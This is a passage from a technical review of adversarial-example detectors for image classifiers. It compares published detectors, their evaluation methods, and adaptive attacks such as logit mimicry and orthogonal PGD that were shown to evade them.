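| DDN, any wrong label | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

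The pixel network is perfect on attacks that use up a perturbation budget, but it is useless on those that look for the smallest change. The sensitivity network does best on the attacks that the pixel network misses. When Li and colleagues combined the two by taking the answer of whichever network was more certain, the AUC was at least 0.98 for every attack. For comparison, they included a detector by Hu and colleagues, which also relies on two tests and assumes that no adversarial example can pass both.

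The comparison by Li and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of depth, because its L2 attacks all minimise distance and its L∞ attacks all use up a perturbation budget. They describe the split as one between L2 and L∞ attacks, but their own derivation is about distance to the boundary and gives no special role to L2. A Carlini-Wagner example with κ = 40 is also an L2 example, and by the formula above its sensitivity should be low. Results from experiments that keep the norm fixed also support depth as the explanation. Feinman's two versions of BIM took the same kind of L∞ step and differed only in when they stopped, yet the dropout signal reversed. Separating the two explanations properly would require shallow L∞ examples and deep L2 examples in the same table.

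The pixel results are harder to interpret. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly the same amount, up or down, and PGD often pushes pixels to the edge of the budget. This creates a very regular pattern that a network can learn, but the pattern comes from the sign in the update rule, not from the perturbation's size or depth. Evidence is mixed on whether detectors trained on one norm work on the other. Metzen and colleagues found that they did on CIFAR-10 when the attack was otherwise the same. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the L2 version of BIM was right only 61% of the time on the L∞ version.

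An AUC of 0.50 shows that one network, trained in one way, found no trace of shallow L2 examples in the pixels, not that no trace exists. Metzen's side network did detect L2 DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, and all of its input was derived from the pixels. The pattern disappears on MNIST, where Li's pixel network had an AUC of at least 0.99 on every attack, including the three that look for the smallest change. The border pixels may well be the reason.

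There is decent evidence that examples very close to the boundary tend to be unstable, and that attacks that keep taking crude steps tend to leave odd activations or regular pixel patterns. But these experiments do not support dividing all adversarial examples into those two groups. EAD's shallow examples got past an LID detector that caught most other shallow ones. Athalye and colleagues made examples that were far enough past the boundary to have high confidence, fit within half the usual perturbation budget, and had LID values that the detector could hardly tell from those of clean images.

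## Tests with many attacks and with unseen attacks

Because a detector trained on one attack often fails on another, researchers have tried to build detectors that need no examples of the attack they must detect. They call these detectors "universal", "attack-agnostic" or "zero-shot". Researchers usually test such a detector by training it on one attack, or on clean images alone, and measuring how well it detects several other attacks.

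These labels do not mean that a detector is secure against the universal threat. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) describe their method as compatible with any network architecture and applicable to images, video and audio. They train a small regression model to predict the features in a classifier's deeper layers from those in its early layers. Attacks affect the layers unequally, so the prediction should be worse for an adversarial input, and the size of the error serves as the suspicion score. Such a detector can work across many networks and media and still miss any perturbation that keeps the prediction error small.

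### Stretching one attack to cover others

In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, started from FGSM alone and tried to generalise from it. They collected 1,000 FGSM perturbations and fitted a multivariate Gaussian to them, with a mean μ for each pixel value and a covariance matrix Σ for how the values vary together. For each training batch i they shifted both at random:

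μᵢ = μ + αᵢmᵢ,  Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢVᵢ

Here mᵢ and Vᵢ are random noise, and αᵢ and βᵢ are random scale factors. They drew fake perturbations from the shifted Gaussian, used a mask to confine them to the detailed and prominent parts of each image, and added them to half of the clean images in the batch. They then trained an image network to distinguish the altered images from the clean ones.

They argue that all adversarial noise under the same norm lies within some distance of FGSM's noise, so enough random shifts will cover it. This theoretical argument is weak support because their definition of "close" sets no limit on that distance, and any two distributions of bounded noise are within some finite distance of each other. For CIFAR-10 images, the covariance matrix alone has 4.7 million free entries, which is a lot for a finite number of batches to cover. An attacker also picks one point for one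 image rather than drawing noise from a distribution, and a detector that separates two distributions almost perfectly can still miss that point.

So the case for the method depends on its experiments. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the detector had an AUC of 0.9931 on MIM, an unseen attack, and between 0.986 and 0.995 on the seven others in the same test. But MIM is BIM with momentum, and BIM is FGSM in small steps, so the training noise came from an attack closely related to the "unseen" one. BIM, PGD and two more of the eight belong to the same family. All eight attacks had the same fixed budget, and the main experiments did not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, so the results provide little evidence about near-optimal perturbations.

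Using MIM as the headline also makes Perturbation Forgery look a little better than the full results do. EPSAD, an earlier detector that uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), had a higher AUC on six of the eight attacks. MIM was one of the two exceptions, with Perturbation Forgery ahead by 0.9931 to 0.9918. Perturbation Forgery's practical advantage is speed, since it takes about five seconds to process 100 images and EPSAD takes about 397.

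EPSAD had an AUC above 0.99 on all eight attacks in the first test, but its AUC fell to 0.47 on Diff-Attack and 0.15 on Diff-PGD, two attacks that use diffusion models to make the altered images look natural. Perturbation Forgery had an AUC of 0.92 on both.

That second success relied on knowledge of the attacks, even though the detector had not seen them. Wang and colleagues knew that generative attacks concentrate their changes in detailed areas, and they designed the mask to imitate this. When they removed the edge filter from the mask, the AUC on Diff-PGD fell to 0.55.

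### A detector that never sees the classifier

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, built a detector, A4D, that uses neither the classifier nor any adversarial training images. It relies on CLIP, a network trained to place pictures and their matching captions close together in a shared space. They wrote ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and used CLIP to measure each image's similarity to each caption.

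A4D rescales the similarity for each caption by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over 200 clean images. It then finds the direction v along which the ten rescaled similarities vary most among those images. The suspicion score of a new image with rescaled similarities u is the dot product u · v.

The table gives AUCs for photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. FGSM, PGD and Square all had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Square tries random square patches and needs no gradients. The average also includes BIM and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

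| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | Square | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

This test included both noisy and near-optimal perturbations, and the detector was much worse on the near-optimal ones. The averages hide most of this gap because only two of the seven attacks search for the smallest perturbation. The gap was even larger for a simple wavelet-based noise estimate. On the Wide ResNet, it had an AUC of 1.00 on FGSM and 0.50 on DeepFool, as Li's pixel network did in earlier experiments.

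Krakover and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the perturbations. CLIP reacts to added noise, and they found that Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations follow the image's edges, while those from the other attacks look more like static. That may be right, but these two attacks also make smaller changes, and CLIP's response grows with the size of the change. Separating the two explanations would require testing CLIP on edge-following perturbations as large as the noisy ones.

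The term "zero-shot" also needs qualifying, because Krakover and colleagues chose the captions by their performance on a validation set that included attacked images. The caption "A noisy image", for example, was useless. They chose the rule for combining the ten similarities in the same way, and the DeiT-Small results in their main table are identical to the ones they used to choose the rule. The rule mattered little, since taking the maximum instead lowered the average AUC only from 0.925 to 0.915. The choice of captions may have mattered more. None of the attacks took the detector into account.

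Their comparison with an older detector, the Mahalanobis detector, shows that transfer can be unpredictable. This detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and it is normally tuned for each attack. On ResNet-34, it had an AUC of 0.92 on PGD when tuned for PGD, but 0.13 in an attack-agnostic version. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the agnostic version did slightly better than the tuned one.

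### Requiring the detector to catch every attack

Suppose a detector catches 95% of noisy attacks and 40% of near-optimal ones. With equal numbers of each, it catches 67.5% overall. But an attacker can choose which kind to use, so the defender needs to know the share of images on which the detector catches both. That share is at most 40%, when the detector catches the noisy attack on every image where it catches the near-optimal one. It is at least 95 + 40 − 100 = 35%, when the detector catches the near-optimal attack on all of the 5% of images where it misses the noisy one.

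The possible share of images on which a detector catches every attack varies more widely as attacks are added. A detector that catches each of ten attacks 95% of the time might catch all ten on anywhere from 50% to 95% of images. To find the actual share, the evaluator has to record which attacks the detector catches on each image.

Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, built their "multi-armed" evaluation around this idea. They attack each image in several ways and discard the attempts that fail to fool the classifier. The image then counts as caught only if the detector rejects every remaining version:

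caught(x) = min over k in A(x) of D(x̂ₖ)

A(x) is the set of attacks that succeed on image x, x̂ₖ is the result of attack k, and D is 1 if the detector rejects x̂ₖ and 0 if not.

They also varied the attacks' objective. The usual loss drives an image away from its true label, often deep into another class. One of their alternatives, based on Gini impurity, drives it towards the point where the classifier is least certain, near the decision boundary. In a toy problem with two classes of points, a detector trained on examples made with the usual loss had 71% accuracy on those examples and 62% on Gini examples. One trained on Gini examples scored 87% on those and 63% on the usual ones. Training on both gave a compromise of 80% on Gini examples and 66% on the usual ones, similar to the modest results of the LID detector trained on mixed confidences.

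On real images, the loss that made attacks hardest to detect depended on the detector. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image. To catch 95% of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, it had to reject 31% of clean images when the attacks used the usual loss and 67% when they used Gini impurity. For LID under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the usual loss was harder to detect, with 82% of clean images rejected compared with 50% for Gini impurity.

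The next table gives the multi-armed results for five detectors, averaged over the norms. NSS tests for disturbances in the statistics of natural images, and MagNet measures how well a network trained on clean images can reconstruct the input. The detectors that needed adversarial training examples used L∞ PGD examples with a budget of about 8/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, clean images rejected to catch 95% | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, clean images rejected to catch 95% |
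|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.72 | 66% | 0.91 | 29% |
| Density and dropout | 0.53 | 95% | 0.52 | 94% |
| LID | 0.64 | 82% | 0.85 | 41% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 74% | 0.73 | 71% |
| MagNet | 0.65 | 70% | 0.93 | 30% |

None of these is usable on CIFAR-10, even though the attackers did not know that a detector existed. However, the numbers do not fully measure the worst case, because Granese and colleagues take the worst case only among attacks with the same norm and budget, then average over the groups. L2 PGD with a budget of 0.125 and L2 PGD with a budget of 2 are in different groups, so an image can count as caught in one and missed in the other. They found that the detectors caught large perturbations more easily than small ones, and the final average mixes the two. Some groups are also harder than others because they contain more attacks. Their L∞ budgets go up to 0.5, half the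 full brightness range, and it is doubtful that every image keeps its true label at that size.

A fully multi-armed test over all perturbation sizes would fix the averaging problem, but it would still cover only a limited set of attacks. Even a perfect score would show only that the detector catches those attacks, at those settings, when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

### Combining several detectors

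If each detector misses some attacks, using several together may help. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) combines four small networks that take only the classifier's logits as input, each trained on attacks with a different loss. For each input, the method computes a weighted average of the four detectors' probabilities. The weights minimise the worst-case regret, which is the largest penalty for not having used the best detector for the attacker's chosen attack. The individual detectors did poorly on attacks outside their training, but the combination matched NSS and often beat it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The attacker again had full access to the classifier and knew nothing about the defence.

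The method is optimal only if, for each attack, at least one of the detectors works. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest member, so if all four give a new kind of adversarial example a low score, the combination does too. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida do prove a limit on the error for a new attack:

new error ≤ old error + d + labelling difference

Here d is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the old and new attacks assign to any set of images. The last term measures how much the correct answers differ between the two settings. If the old attacks produce images in some set 80% of the time and the new attack does so 30% of the time, d is at least 1, and the theorem allows an error of 100%. The theorem can give a useful limit on the error for new attacks that resemble the old ones, but an attacker has no reason to choose a similar attack.

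### False alarms and batches

Even a detector that catches every attack in the test may be unusable if attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the usual 5% false-positive rate produces about 500 false alarms per attack. Reducing that to one false alarm per attack requires a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

An AUC doesn't tell the defender what happens at that rate. As an illustration, assume that the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow two bell curves of equal width. The share of attacks caught is then

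Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) )

where FPR is the false-positive rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to the AUC of Perturbation Forgery on MIM, and to A4D's average and Carlini-Wagner results on the Wide ResNet.

| AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 97% | 88% | 41% |
| 0.925 | 65% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.78 | 29% | 11% | 0.4% |

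Real detector scores may not follow bell curves, and detectors with the same AUC can perform differently. In MEAD's tests with rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, NSS had an AUC of 0.885 and LID had 0.880, but to catch 95% of the attacks, NSS rejected 39% of clean images and LID rejected 58%.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) controls false alarms by testing a batch of inputs together. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean images by the spread of the classifier's features and by how much each image's features vary under random noise. With the paper's similarity measure, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images. USAD combines the differences into one number, then pools the batch with the reference set and recomputes the number for many random splits. It flags the batch only if the real split gives a number in the top 5%. If every image is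 clean, the real split is equivalent to another random split, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per batch.

Over 10,000 clean inputs in batches of 50, that allows about ten false alarms. But USAD does not identify which images in a flagged batch are adversarial, so a defender who rejects every flagged batch loses about 500 clean images.

When all 50 images in a batch were adversarial, USAD flagged at least 98% of CIFAR-10 batches for each of five attacks with a budget of 4/255. With a budget of 1/255, the rate ranged from 22% for BIM to 81% for FGSM. The smaller budget is half the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to flip a CIFAR-10 label, so it is a reasonable stand-in for near-optimal perturbations.

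Mixed batches are much harder. The table shows how often USAD flagged batches containing some PGD examples with the usual budget of 8/255.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

One adversarial image in a batch of 50 raises the alarm no more often than chance. Larger batches give limited help because the effective sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m incoming ones. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 incoming images raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91. Zhou and colleagues show that when the adversarial share halves, the test needs about four times the effective sample size to keep the same miss rate. An attacker who can spread attacks among ordinary traffic can therefore easily evade the test.

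Zhou and colleagues also tested USAD against an attack with a budget of 4/255 that was designed to both fool the classifier and lower USAD's score. USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten when every input was adversarial, and nearly all such batches of 20 or more. Wang and colleagues gave several fixed-budget attacks access to Perturbation Forgery, also at 4/255, and the detector kept an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

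Zhou and colleagues then tried a Carlini-Wagner attack with an added term for evading the detector. Its perturbations had an average L2 distance of only 0.072. Perturbation Forgery detected none of them, and USAD flagged 45% of the fully adversarial batches of 50. These perturbations were both smaller than the earlier ones and designed to evade the detector, and Zhou and colleagues did not report Perturbation Forgery's results without the evasion term. So it is unclear how much of its failure came from evasion and how much from a weakness against near-optimal perturbations that the original tests would have missed.

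## Attacks designed around the detector

Perturbation Forgery's worst result came from an attack with an extra term for evading the detector. Anyone who knows that a detector exists can add such a term, so tests without one cannot show whether a detector is secure. Athalye and colleagues add that the attacker moves last, so if the defender changes the defence after a test, the attacker may change the attack too.

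### Ten detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They first attacked the classifier alone with their own L2 attack and checked how many of the resulting adversarial examples each detector caught. They then looked for attacks that would fool the classifier and the detector together. Every attack had to reach a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

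Even in the first round, when nobody was trying to evade them, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. The original tests had often used weak attacks. Metzen's side network, for instance, did far worse on Carlini-Wagner examples than on those from FGSM and JSMA.

Xin Li and Fuxin Li's detector runs a chain of tests on the network's hidden layers and rejects an image if it fails any of them. The first test had caught 80% of the examples from an early attack with no false alarms. Against Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, the same test caught 56% and wrongly rejected 40% of clean images. False alarms accumulate along the chain, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that the full detector would reject 98% of clean images, the same rate as eight independent tests that each wrongly reject 40%.

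Another of the ten detectors blurs each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it. The study counted this as a detector, although it repairs images instead of rejecting them. In the first round, the blur removed the wrong label from 80% of the shallow adversarial examples. An attacker who knew nothing about the blur could still succeed with noisier perturbations, at about three times the usual distance. An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as an extra first layer of the network and run the ordinary attack on the longer network, which did not increase the average distance.

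### Combining the classifier and the detector

Most detectors are harder to absorb than a blur, because the attacker now has two goals. Carlini and Wagner turned them into one by building a combined network with an extra class for "adversarial". Write Z(x)ᵢ for the classifier's logits on its N ordinary classes, and D(x) for the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. The combined network G has the logits

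G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1 to N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z(x)ⱼ, where n = N

Suppose the target is "dog" and the current image has logits of 8 for dog and 5 for cat, with D = 0.5. The classifier alone would answer "dog", but the extra class has a logit of 1.5 × 8 = 12, so the combined network answers "adversarial". The Carlini-Wagner loss for "dog" is 12 − 8 = 4, and the search goes on. If it finds an image with the same two logits but D = −0.25, the extra logit is only 6, and the combined network answers "dog". That image fools the classifier and passes the detector. (The construction needs the highest logit to be positive. With a negative one, the multiplication would have the opposite effect.)

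The attack then runs on G as it would on an ordinary classifier. It always succeeded against Gong's detector and completely defeated Metzen's. Grosse's detector already had an "adversarial" class, so the ordinary attack worked on it unchanged.

| Detector | Dataset | Mean L2 distance without detector | Mean L2 distance when evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
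| Gong, second network on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen, side network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Grosse's detector caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner examples when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker knew about the detector, it caught none, and the perturbations were only 10% larger.

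Two more of the ten relied on principal components, the directions along which a dataset varies most. Hendrycks and Gimpel's test looks for unusual activity in the components that clean images hardly use. An attacker can evade it by leaving those components alone and changing only the others. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to confine attackers to the main components by discarding the minor ones before classification. Fooling their network took nearly three times as much distortion with 25 components as with all 784, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool.

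The density detector needed a different approach. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to their usual loss ℓ:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 ) )

K is the kernel density from Feinman's detector, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty disappears once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images. The search first found an ordinary adversarial example, then moved it until its density was high enough. This worked on MNIST, but the average distance was 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector had already failed against the unaware attacker, so this attack was not needed.

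### The dropout detector and the wrong loss

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector through the combined network, replacing D with the amount of disagreement above the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector withstands most adaptive attacks.

The problem was in their loss function. The detector computes disagreement from the network's probabilities, not its logits, and the sensitivity of a probability to the logits varies widely. With two classes, if the leading class's logit is higher by g, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The slope of this curve is 0.25 at g = 0 and about 0.000045 at g = 10, which is about 5,500 times smaller. The attack uses one constant, c, to balance the size of the perturbation against the rest of the loss, and no single value works across that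 range.

Their second attempt left the disagreement measure out altogether. They sampled several thinned versions of the network, each with its own fixed set of missing units, and looked for an image that every one of them would assign to the target class t:

ℓ′(x′) = Σ over k of max( max over i≠t of Zₖ(x′)ᵢ − Zₖ(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Zₖ is the list of logits from the k-th thinned network. If enough of these networks classify the input as the target, other random versions probably will too, and the disagreement will be low. This loss uses only logits, so it avoids the scaling problem. The attack using this loss succeeded 98% of the time.

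Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, because evading it took about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10. They still counted it as a failure because people could not see the changes. Under a fixed budget, whether the detector counts as secure depends on the budget's size. The average evasive example had an L2 distance of 1.1, which is within a budget of 2 but far outside a budget of 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that the detector is insecure against fairly large perturbations, but not whether it is secure against near-optimal ones, since a better attack might have evaded it with a smaller change.

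### Copying the statistics that the detector checks

In 2019 Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector in a paper called *The Odds Are Odd*. It seemed to handle both shallow and deep adversarial examples. Like Huang's detector, it adds random noise δ to the image, but it measures changes in logits. For the predicted class y and each other class i, it computes

Δ = E[ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ᵧ ] + ( Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ )

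The second bracket is the predicted class's lead before the noise, and the first term is the negative of its average lead afterwards. Δ is therefore how much the noise reduces that lead, and the detector rejects images for which Δ is too large.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used this split to explain why standard attacks fail against the detector. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their argument.

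| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead after noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Shallow, from Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Deep, from PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Built to resemble a clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Noise changes the label of a shallow adversarial example. In a deep one, the wrong label's lead over the others starts out so large that noise can reduce it by a lot. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD's gradients over many random noise samples. This made the wrong label more stable, but the attack still aimed for maximum confidence, so the starting lead stayed abnormally large.

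Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked a clean image from the target class and used PGD to bring the altered image's logits as close as possible to those of the clean one:

minimise ‖ Z(x′) − Z(xₜ) ‖²

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one type of noise but only 10% when it combined ten types, because each threshold had to be looser to keep the overall false-positive rate constant. Averaging the new objective over random noise reduced detection to 0%.

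Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed almost the same attack, which they called logit mimicry. For each class they recorded the average logits of clean images, h, and the average logits of the same images with noise added, h′. The attack then minimises

0.25 · ‖ Z(x′) − hₜ ‖ + 0.75 · ‖ Z(x′ + δ) − h′ₜ ‖

They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network trained on the logits with and without noise. The table gives the share of adversarial examples caught on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, for one of the four noise levels they tried. The perturbation budget was about 3% of the pixel range throughout.

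| Attack | Roth's test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a high-confidence Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The detectors rejected mimicry examples less often than they rejected clean images, which suggests that the mimicry examples were a little too typical. Clean images vary around their class average, while every mimicry example for a class is made to match that average. A detector could learn to detect this lack of variation. When Hosseini and colleagues trained a new network on mimicry examples, it detected 62.7% of them.

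They then added the new network's own loss to the attack, and the detection rate fell to 1.7%. Finally, they trained a detector for 25 rounds, each time attacking the latest version and training it on the results. That detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples but only 2.9% of examples made to evade it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested one small detector design on one ordinary classifier, with 1,000 new adversarial examples per round. That is too narrow a test to support their conclusion that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that logit matching is hard when the classifier has been adversarially trained, meaning trained to label adversarial examples correctly. They expected their attack to fail against Roth's test on such a classifier, and left open whether another attack would work.

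### When the two goals conflict

Logit mimicry requires the attacker to work out which statistics matter. A more general attack minimises the weighted sum L + λg, where L is the classifier's loss for the target class and g is the detector's score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why this often fails.

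Suppose that the classifier is fooled when L is below zero and that the detector accepts the image when g is below zero. One candidate image has L = 0.2 and g = −5, and another has L = −0.1 and g = −0.1. Only the second is a working adversarial example. With λ = 1, however, the sums L + λg are −4.8 and −0.2, so minimising the sum selects the first. Its perturbation pushes g further below zero than necessary, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. A different λ could fix this case, but the attacker does not know the right value in advance, and that value may change during the search.

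At each step, their selective attack optimizes against only the classifier if the image does not yet have the target label, and against only the detector if it does. This avoids summing the two objectives, so the attack spends no more effort on a goal it has already met.

This can still go back and forth, because a step that helps with one goal may undo progress on the other. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If a is the gradient of the classifier's loss and b is the gradient of the detector's score, a step on the classifier uses

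a′ = a − ( a·b / ‖b‖² ) · b

Suppose a = (3, 1) and b = (−2, 1). Then a·b = −5, so moving against a to lower the classifier's loss would raise the detector's suspicion score. The formula gives a′ = (1, 2), which is perpendicular to b. A small move against a′ leaves the detector's score unchanged and lowers the classifier's loss about 71% as much as a move of the same length against a. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, a′ would be zero and this method would give the attacker no direction to move in.

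Bryniarski and colleagues tested both versions on four detectors that nobody had fully broken:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier with hidden weak spots that attract attacks, then checks whether an image's activations match the signature of one.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network on activations from the classifier's later layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a second classifier that transforms the image first.
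- The steganalysis detector, the only one tested on ImageNet, looks at how neighbouring pixels differ.

Each attack had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows how often it both reached that class and passed the detector, using the better of the two versions.

| Detector | Attack success in the designers' tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
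|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | 13% at most | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% at most | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual perturbation budget of about 8/255, the attacks always succeeded. Even when the detector was set to reject half of all clean images, most attacks still evaded detection.

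The smaller budget of 0.01 is more informative about near-optimal perturbations. It is about two and a half brightness levels, not much more than the average of two levels that an earlier attack needed just to change the label of an undefended CIFAR-10 image. Even with this budget, the attacks reached a particular wrong class and passed the detector at least 83% of the time. The detector may not have caused all of the failures, because a budget this small may not be enough to reach every target class.

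The steganalysis result is a little weaker than the other three. Bryniarski and colleagues used the designers' own code for those, but they had to re-implement the steganalysis detector and replaced its original classifier with a small neural network. They therefore tested whether the pixel statistics can support a secure detector, not the published detector itself.

Neither version of the attack was always better. Against dense layer analysis with a budget of 0.01, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time and the selective one 83%. Against the honeypot with a 50% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective one 51%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against using their method on new detectors without considering whether it fits.

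### Matching clean images at every layer

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes the statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA), which is meant to work without being tailored to a particular detector. Many detectors assume that adversarial images produce unusual activations somewhere in the network, so SIA tries to make activations look normal throughout the network.

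It relies on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how different two sets of images are. Let k be a similarity that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within set A + average k within set B − 2 · average k between A and B

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of images is near zero if images from different sets are as similar to each other as images from the same set. Grosse and colleagues proposed MMD as a detector in 2017, but Carlini and Wagner found that it could not distinguish adversarial images from clean ones even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A later detector, SAMMD, applied MMD to the activations of a network's second-to-last layer. It needed 30 images to detect PGD every time, and 50 for the hardest of three standard attacks.

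SIA uses the same measure as a loss. It alters a batch of 250 images together and minimises

γ · Σ over layers i of MMDᵢ(clean images, altered images) + Σ over images j of L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ)

The first sum makes the batch resemble clean images of the target classes at each layer. The second gives every image j its target label tⱼ, and γ sets the balance between them.

Kaya and colleagues first matched only one layer. SAMMD then flagged 1% of batches of 100 images, but similar tests on the earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100%. When they matched the fifth layer, a test on that layer flagged 3% of batches, and a test on the fourteenth flagged all of them. When they matched all layers of a CIFAR-10 network, the network gave 97% of the altered images their target label, and no layer's test flagged more than 3% of batches of 100.

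Copying the activations of a single clean image at every layer did not work, although logit matching does something close to this at the last layer. Two images that are similar at one layer are often dissimilar at another, so an altered image can't easily stay close to the same clean image throughout. The rank correlation between distances at the second and fifth layers was 0.77, but between the second and fourteenth it was only 0.16. SIA only has to match the overall distribution of clean activations, so an altered image can resemble one clean image at an early layer and a different one at a later layer.

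The attack still involves a trade-off between getting the target label and evading detection. Raising γ from 1 to 128 cut the share of batches of 300 that SAMMD flagged from 20% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of images that got their target label from 100% to 58%. The 97% above was for γ = 32.

Kaya and colleagues also tried SIA on detectors that examine one image at a time. The table shows the percentage of clean images each detector had to reject to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. A detector that guessed at random would reject 95% of the clean images.

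| Detector | Against PGD | Against SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender, a model of each class's activations | 34% | 92% |
| Roth's noise test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA, nearest neighbours at several layers | 83% | 90% |

None of the four detectors is usable against SIA, but some were already poor against PGD. On another measure, which covers only low false-positive rates and on which guessing scores 0.5, Roth's test fell only from 0.71 to 0.65. Logit mimicry, which is designed to defeat that test, reduced its detection rate to almost zero. The experiments used different networks and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that testing a detector with a general attack can make it look stronger than it is.

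SIA has limits against batch tests too. When SAMMD was tuned on 1,000 adversarial images and had another 1,000 to test, it flagged 78% of batches. SIA was also less effective against an adversarially trained classifier. At a budget of 0.03, only 42% of its images got their target label, and SAMMD flagged 37% of batches of 300. PGD had the same success rate, but SAMMD flagged every PGD batch.

### Why the detectors failed

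Many detectors relied on features that particular attacks produced but didn't need. The clearest example is MNIST's border pixels, which an attacker has no need to change. One way to test whether an attack needs a feature is to measure how much larger the perturbation must be to avoid producing it. Evading Metzen's detector added only 0.06 to the average L2 distance on CIFAR-10, so the attack had almost no need for the features it detected. Evading the density detector on MNIST nearly doubled the distance, so the feature it used had some real connection to being adversarial. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density detector works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type that resists attacks better on MNIST.

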